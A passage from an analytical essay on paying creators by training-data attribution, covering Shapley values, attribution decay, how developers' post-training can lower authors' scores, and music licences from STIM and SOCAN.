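Both experiments define a catalogue's true contribution as the effect of removing only that catalogue. This leave-one-out score can differ greatly from a Shapley value when catalogues overlap, so a method that recovered the Shapley values exactly could look inaccurate. The experiments therefore show that four gradient methods are poor at predicting the effect of removing a catalogue, but they don't show how well any method estimates Shapley values.

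The standard also contains training noise, because the researchers trained each version of the audio model only once. After correction for scale, informativeness is the squared correlation between a catalogue's scores and its true contributions across outputs. A signal-to-noise ratio of 1 requires a correlation of 0.71. If training noise had more variance than the real contributions, even a perfect method would fall short of that correlation, according to the noise formula introduced with the linear datamodeling score. So some of the apparent inaccuracy could come from the standard itself.

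It is also uncertain how well the results apply to contracts, because the experiments compare individual clips and contracts would cover months. If the platform added up the scores for a month's outputs, independent errors would partly cancel, but a lasting shift in what users request would still show. Monthly scores could therefore be more informative than scores for single clips.

However, 22 catalogues are an easier test than a commercial model trained on the work of many thousands of artists. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) reports on an MIT study of image generators, including one trained on public-domain art by 744 artists. The study found that the more data a model learns from, the less any one example affects a particular output, an effect the researchers call attribution decay. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author*, removing every image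 by one artist often leaves the output unchanged at large enough scales.

Leave-one-out scores miss joint contributions when owners' data overlaps. MIT's account concludes that the connection between output and training data has disappeared, which is too strong if it includes those contributions. Attribution decay is strong evidence against paying by leave-one-out scores. For Shapley values, it means that individual shares become very small and hard to estimate, though not necessarily zero.

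### Scores that stay the same whatever the model generates

A per-output royalty makes sense only if the scores depend on the output. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, tested whether they do, using four music models fine-tuned on 30,000 ten-second segments. They split each training segment's score into its average over all 480 outputs, a part shared by a group of related outputs, and a part specific to one output.

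The average across all outputs accounted for 2% to 4% of the variation in scores under TRAK's standard setting, 6% to 13% under LoGra and 14% to 65% under TracIn, an older gradient method. Chance would produce 0.2%. Payments based on unadjusted scores would go partly to the same tracks whatever the user requested.

Those tracks may still deserve some payment. When the team retrained the models without the segments that had the highest averages across all outputs, the likelihood of the outputs fell more than when it removed random segments. The shared part of the scores therefore seems to reflect a contribution to the model as a whole. A developer could pay for the shared part from a fixed fund and reserve per-output royalties for the part specific to each output.

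*ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) evaluates attribution methods without retraining by comparing the scores each method produces for different outputs. For a model of piano music, its measures ranked four attribution methods in the same order as tests based on retraining did. For an audio model, several methods each produced nearly the same ranking of training segments for every output. Scores that barely vary between outputs are clearly unsuitable for per-output payment, though scores that do vary can still be wrong.

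Some developers prefer to avoid influence estimates. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, consider them not yet reliable enough for royalties. Most of the team works for the music company Neutune, whose generator builds each instrumental part from reference recordings and records which ones it used. Replacing a reference recording changed the timbre of the generated part, which supports crediting that recording. But as with payment for retrieved documents, this record leaves out what the model learned from its other training music.

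### Effort and competition

The case for fixed fees assumes that the music already exists. In an extension of the model, *What's a Credit Worth?* lets creators choose how much effort to put into their work, and a creator on a pure fixed fee makes no effort. For three example creators with a risk aversion of 2, the royalty rate that best encouraged effort was about 98%, while their benchmark rates were at most 38%. Very high rates can reduce effort, because the creator bears too much risk. The case for fixed fees is therefore much stronger for old catalogues than for new work.

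Competition may not improve the scores either. In the model, platforms compete for exclusive rights to a catalogue, and the creator joins the one that offers the most valuable contract. A platform with less accurate attribution than the leader gains nothing from improvements that still leave it behind, because they only raise the creator's alternative offer, which the leader then has to match.

Creators would also have a reason to manipulate the scores if they reported them themselves. A creator could report scores with the same average but less variation, which would reduce their risk without lowering their average payment. No contract of the form $f+\rho v$ can prevent this. The paper recommends that the platform compute the scores under independent oversight. This stops creators from altering the scores, but the developer still controls the model that the scores describe.

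### Authors' shares after ordinary post-training

Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, tested whether a developer could reduce payments to authors using only ordinary post-training, the further training that developers do after a model's main training and before its release. They assumed that an honest third party receives the authentic training data, chooses the attribution method and examines the same model that serves users. The developer could not see or query the attribution scores.

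The team trained a small language model with 11 million parameters on 20 popular public-domain books. They treated five books as free for the developer to use and the other 15 as requiring payment to their authors, and repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the books. The model continued 200 passages, ten from each book. At five points in each continuation, the team assigned equal payments to the 1,000 highest-scoring training examples, a rule taken from *Computational Copyright* (2023), an earlier royalty proposal for AI music.

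The table shows the authors' share of each dollar before post-training and after it at three strengths. It also shows how often the model correctly predicted the next character in unseen text by those authors, and how often GPT-4o, as judge, matched a continuation to the book the passage came from.

| | Share under TRAK | Share under LoGra | Prediction accuracy | Correct book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
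| Original model | 72 cents | 72 cents | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Mildest | 65 cents (−9.1%) | 67 cents (−6.9%) | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| Intermediate | 47 cents (−35.8%) | 61 cents (−15.3%) | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Strongest | 26 cents (−62.5%) | 60 cents (−16.7%) | 48.4% | 82.1% |

Some authors lost far more than the average. With the strongest version, the worst-hit author's share fell by 88.6% under TRAK and 43.4% under LoGra. Keating and colleagues attribute the shift to gradient methods, which can give high scores to text that the model predicts poorly, because such text produces large gradients. An author's score can therefore fall as the model learns their work better.

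The evidence is mixed on whether the developer kept the value of the authors' work. The judge recognised the authors' styles more often after post-training, but prediction accuracy on their unseen text fell by 20 percentage points in the strongest version and by almost 8 in the mildest. The team suspects overfitting, at least in the mildest version. A commercial developer would probably not accept such losses to save on royalties, so the 62.5% figure is evidence that the scores can be manipulated, but not that manipulating them would be profitable.

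The experiment also covered only one very small model, English-language books and two attribution methods. The team plans tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. It does not claim that every attribution-based payment rule has this weakness.

### Would Shapley values resist the same pressure?

Keating and colleagues did not test Shapley values from retrained models. The specific weakness they found should not carry over directly, because calculating these values involves the probability that each coalition's model assigns to the output and does not involve the size of a training example's gradient.

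The developer's control over training does carry over. A coalition's utility depends on the whole training procedure, so the auditor would have to repeat the post-training for every coalition. If the auditor left post-training out to save computation, the values would describe a different model from the one that produced the output. If the auditor used short fine-tuning instead of full retraining, the developer might prefer a version that leaves in much of the influence of absent owners' data, since that influence moves everyone's value towards an equal share and could shift money to data the developer owns.

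A developer can also reduce payments by adding free data that resembles a paid collection. In the three-owner example, suppose A and C are outside owners and the developer owns B. Without B, the Shapley values are 6 for A and 2 for C, so A gets 75% of the money. Adding B raises the model's utility from 8 to 9 but lowers A's share to 39%, and the developer keeps B's 39%. This outcome is unreasonable if the developer made B by imitating A's work, but the Shapley formula doesn't account for how B was made.

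In-Run Data Shapley is harder to judge because it also uses products of gradients. It adds up credit over every training step, so an auditor who tracked post-training as well would credit authors for what the model learned from them at that stage. It would take an experiment to find out whether this would protect their payments.

### What existing licences compute

Most present arrangements avoid these problems by not measuring influence. *What's a Credit Worth?* reports that when AI companies do license music, they typically negotiate flat fees for a catalogue or genre. A per-work settlement, such as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of claims over pirated books, needs only a list of titles and their owners. That settlement received final approval in July 2026, The Rio Times reported in "Where US Courts Stand on AI Training" (November 2026).

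In September 2025, the Swedish music collecting society STIM announced a licence for Songfox, a start-up whose users generate songs. Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews that the company Sureel would trace the outputs back to human-made works. STIM's *License for AI services* requires the AI company to use an approved attribution provider and to report which recordings and works influenced the generated music, and how much.

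STIM shares payments for training equally among all the works in the licence. It divides payments for generated music by attribution where attribution is reliable, and otherwise by how the AI service used the works in its training data. STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and will at first require monthly reports so that it can evaluate the technology.

This combination resembles the contract in *What's a Credit Worth?*, which has one part that depends on the scores and one that does not. But STIM's published terms do not specify how it will decide whether attribution is reliable. The music experiments suggest that a convincing test would require retraining at least some models without particular catalogues.

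In Canada, SOCAN (2026) announced a collaboration with Musical AI in July. Musical AI's technology assesses influence separately for recordings and compositions, which often have different owners. SOCAN Magazine's *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators* describes the collaboration as exploratory and tells members that the collaboration does not give AI companies permission to use their music.

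| Arrangement | What determines an owner's payment |
|---|---|
| Flat-fee licence | Negotiation |
| Per-work settlement | Number of eligible works |
| STIM, training | Equal amount for each work |
| STIM, generated music | Attribution reports, or use in training if these are unreliable |
| SOCAN and Musical AI | Not yet decided |

The published terms of STIM and SOCAN do not mention Shapley values or give a formula for influence. The providers' descriptions are also brief, and the percentages they mention do not show what the underlying scores measure. An older product page from Sureel describes a method for images that encodes the training set, the prompt and the output, then gives each creator a percentage. In 2024, SOCAN Magazine reported a similar claim by Musical AI's co-founder, that the company's technology could determine by percentage which songs most influenced a new one.

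The provider's independence also matters. Music Business Worldwide's *Sweden's STIM has launched the world's first AI license* quotes STIM's requirement for "neutral, third-party attribution technology". In June 2026, Warner Music Group (2026) announced an agreement to buy Sureel. The deal would make a major rights holder the owner of a company that measures how much its own music, and its competitors', influenced each output. Without a published formula or an outside audit, other owners would have little way to check the results.

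### When payment for data replaces sales

Even accurate and honest scores would not show how payment affects creators' other income. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells creators' work alongside AI-generated work, as some stock-photo sites do. The model has two creators, one of whom produces higher-quality work. The platform sets one price for both creators' work and another for AI output, and a creator who leaves takes their training data with them.

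Suppose staying on the platform costs the lower-quality creator 5 dollars a month. If the platform pays nothing for training data, it must price creators' work so that this creator earns at least 5 dollars from sales, or it will lose the data. If the creator receives 6 dollars from AI revenue, they will stay even if they sell nothing. The platform can then raise the price of creators' work and move customers to the AI.

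In the model's main result, the lower-quality creator loses all sales when the platform must pay for data, even though the AI's quality and price stay the same. Both creators still earn more, because their data income more than replaces the lost sales. Consumers are worse off because human-made work becomes more expensive.

The main version of the model divides the creators' share of AI revenue equally, so it does not depend on attribution. Luo and colleagues also consider payments weighted by each creator's contribution to AI quality. Displacement persists if both creators' work is equally useful for training relative to its quality, although more of the money then goes to the higher-quality creator. If one creator's data adds very little, a weighted payment may be too small to keep them on the platform after they lose their sales.

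The argument depends on creators being able to withdraw their data, so it fits a platform that needs their continuing permission better than a developer who has already trained on their work and can keep using the model after they leave. Such a developer does not need to protect sales to keep the data, with or without a payment rule.
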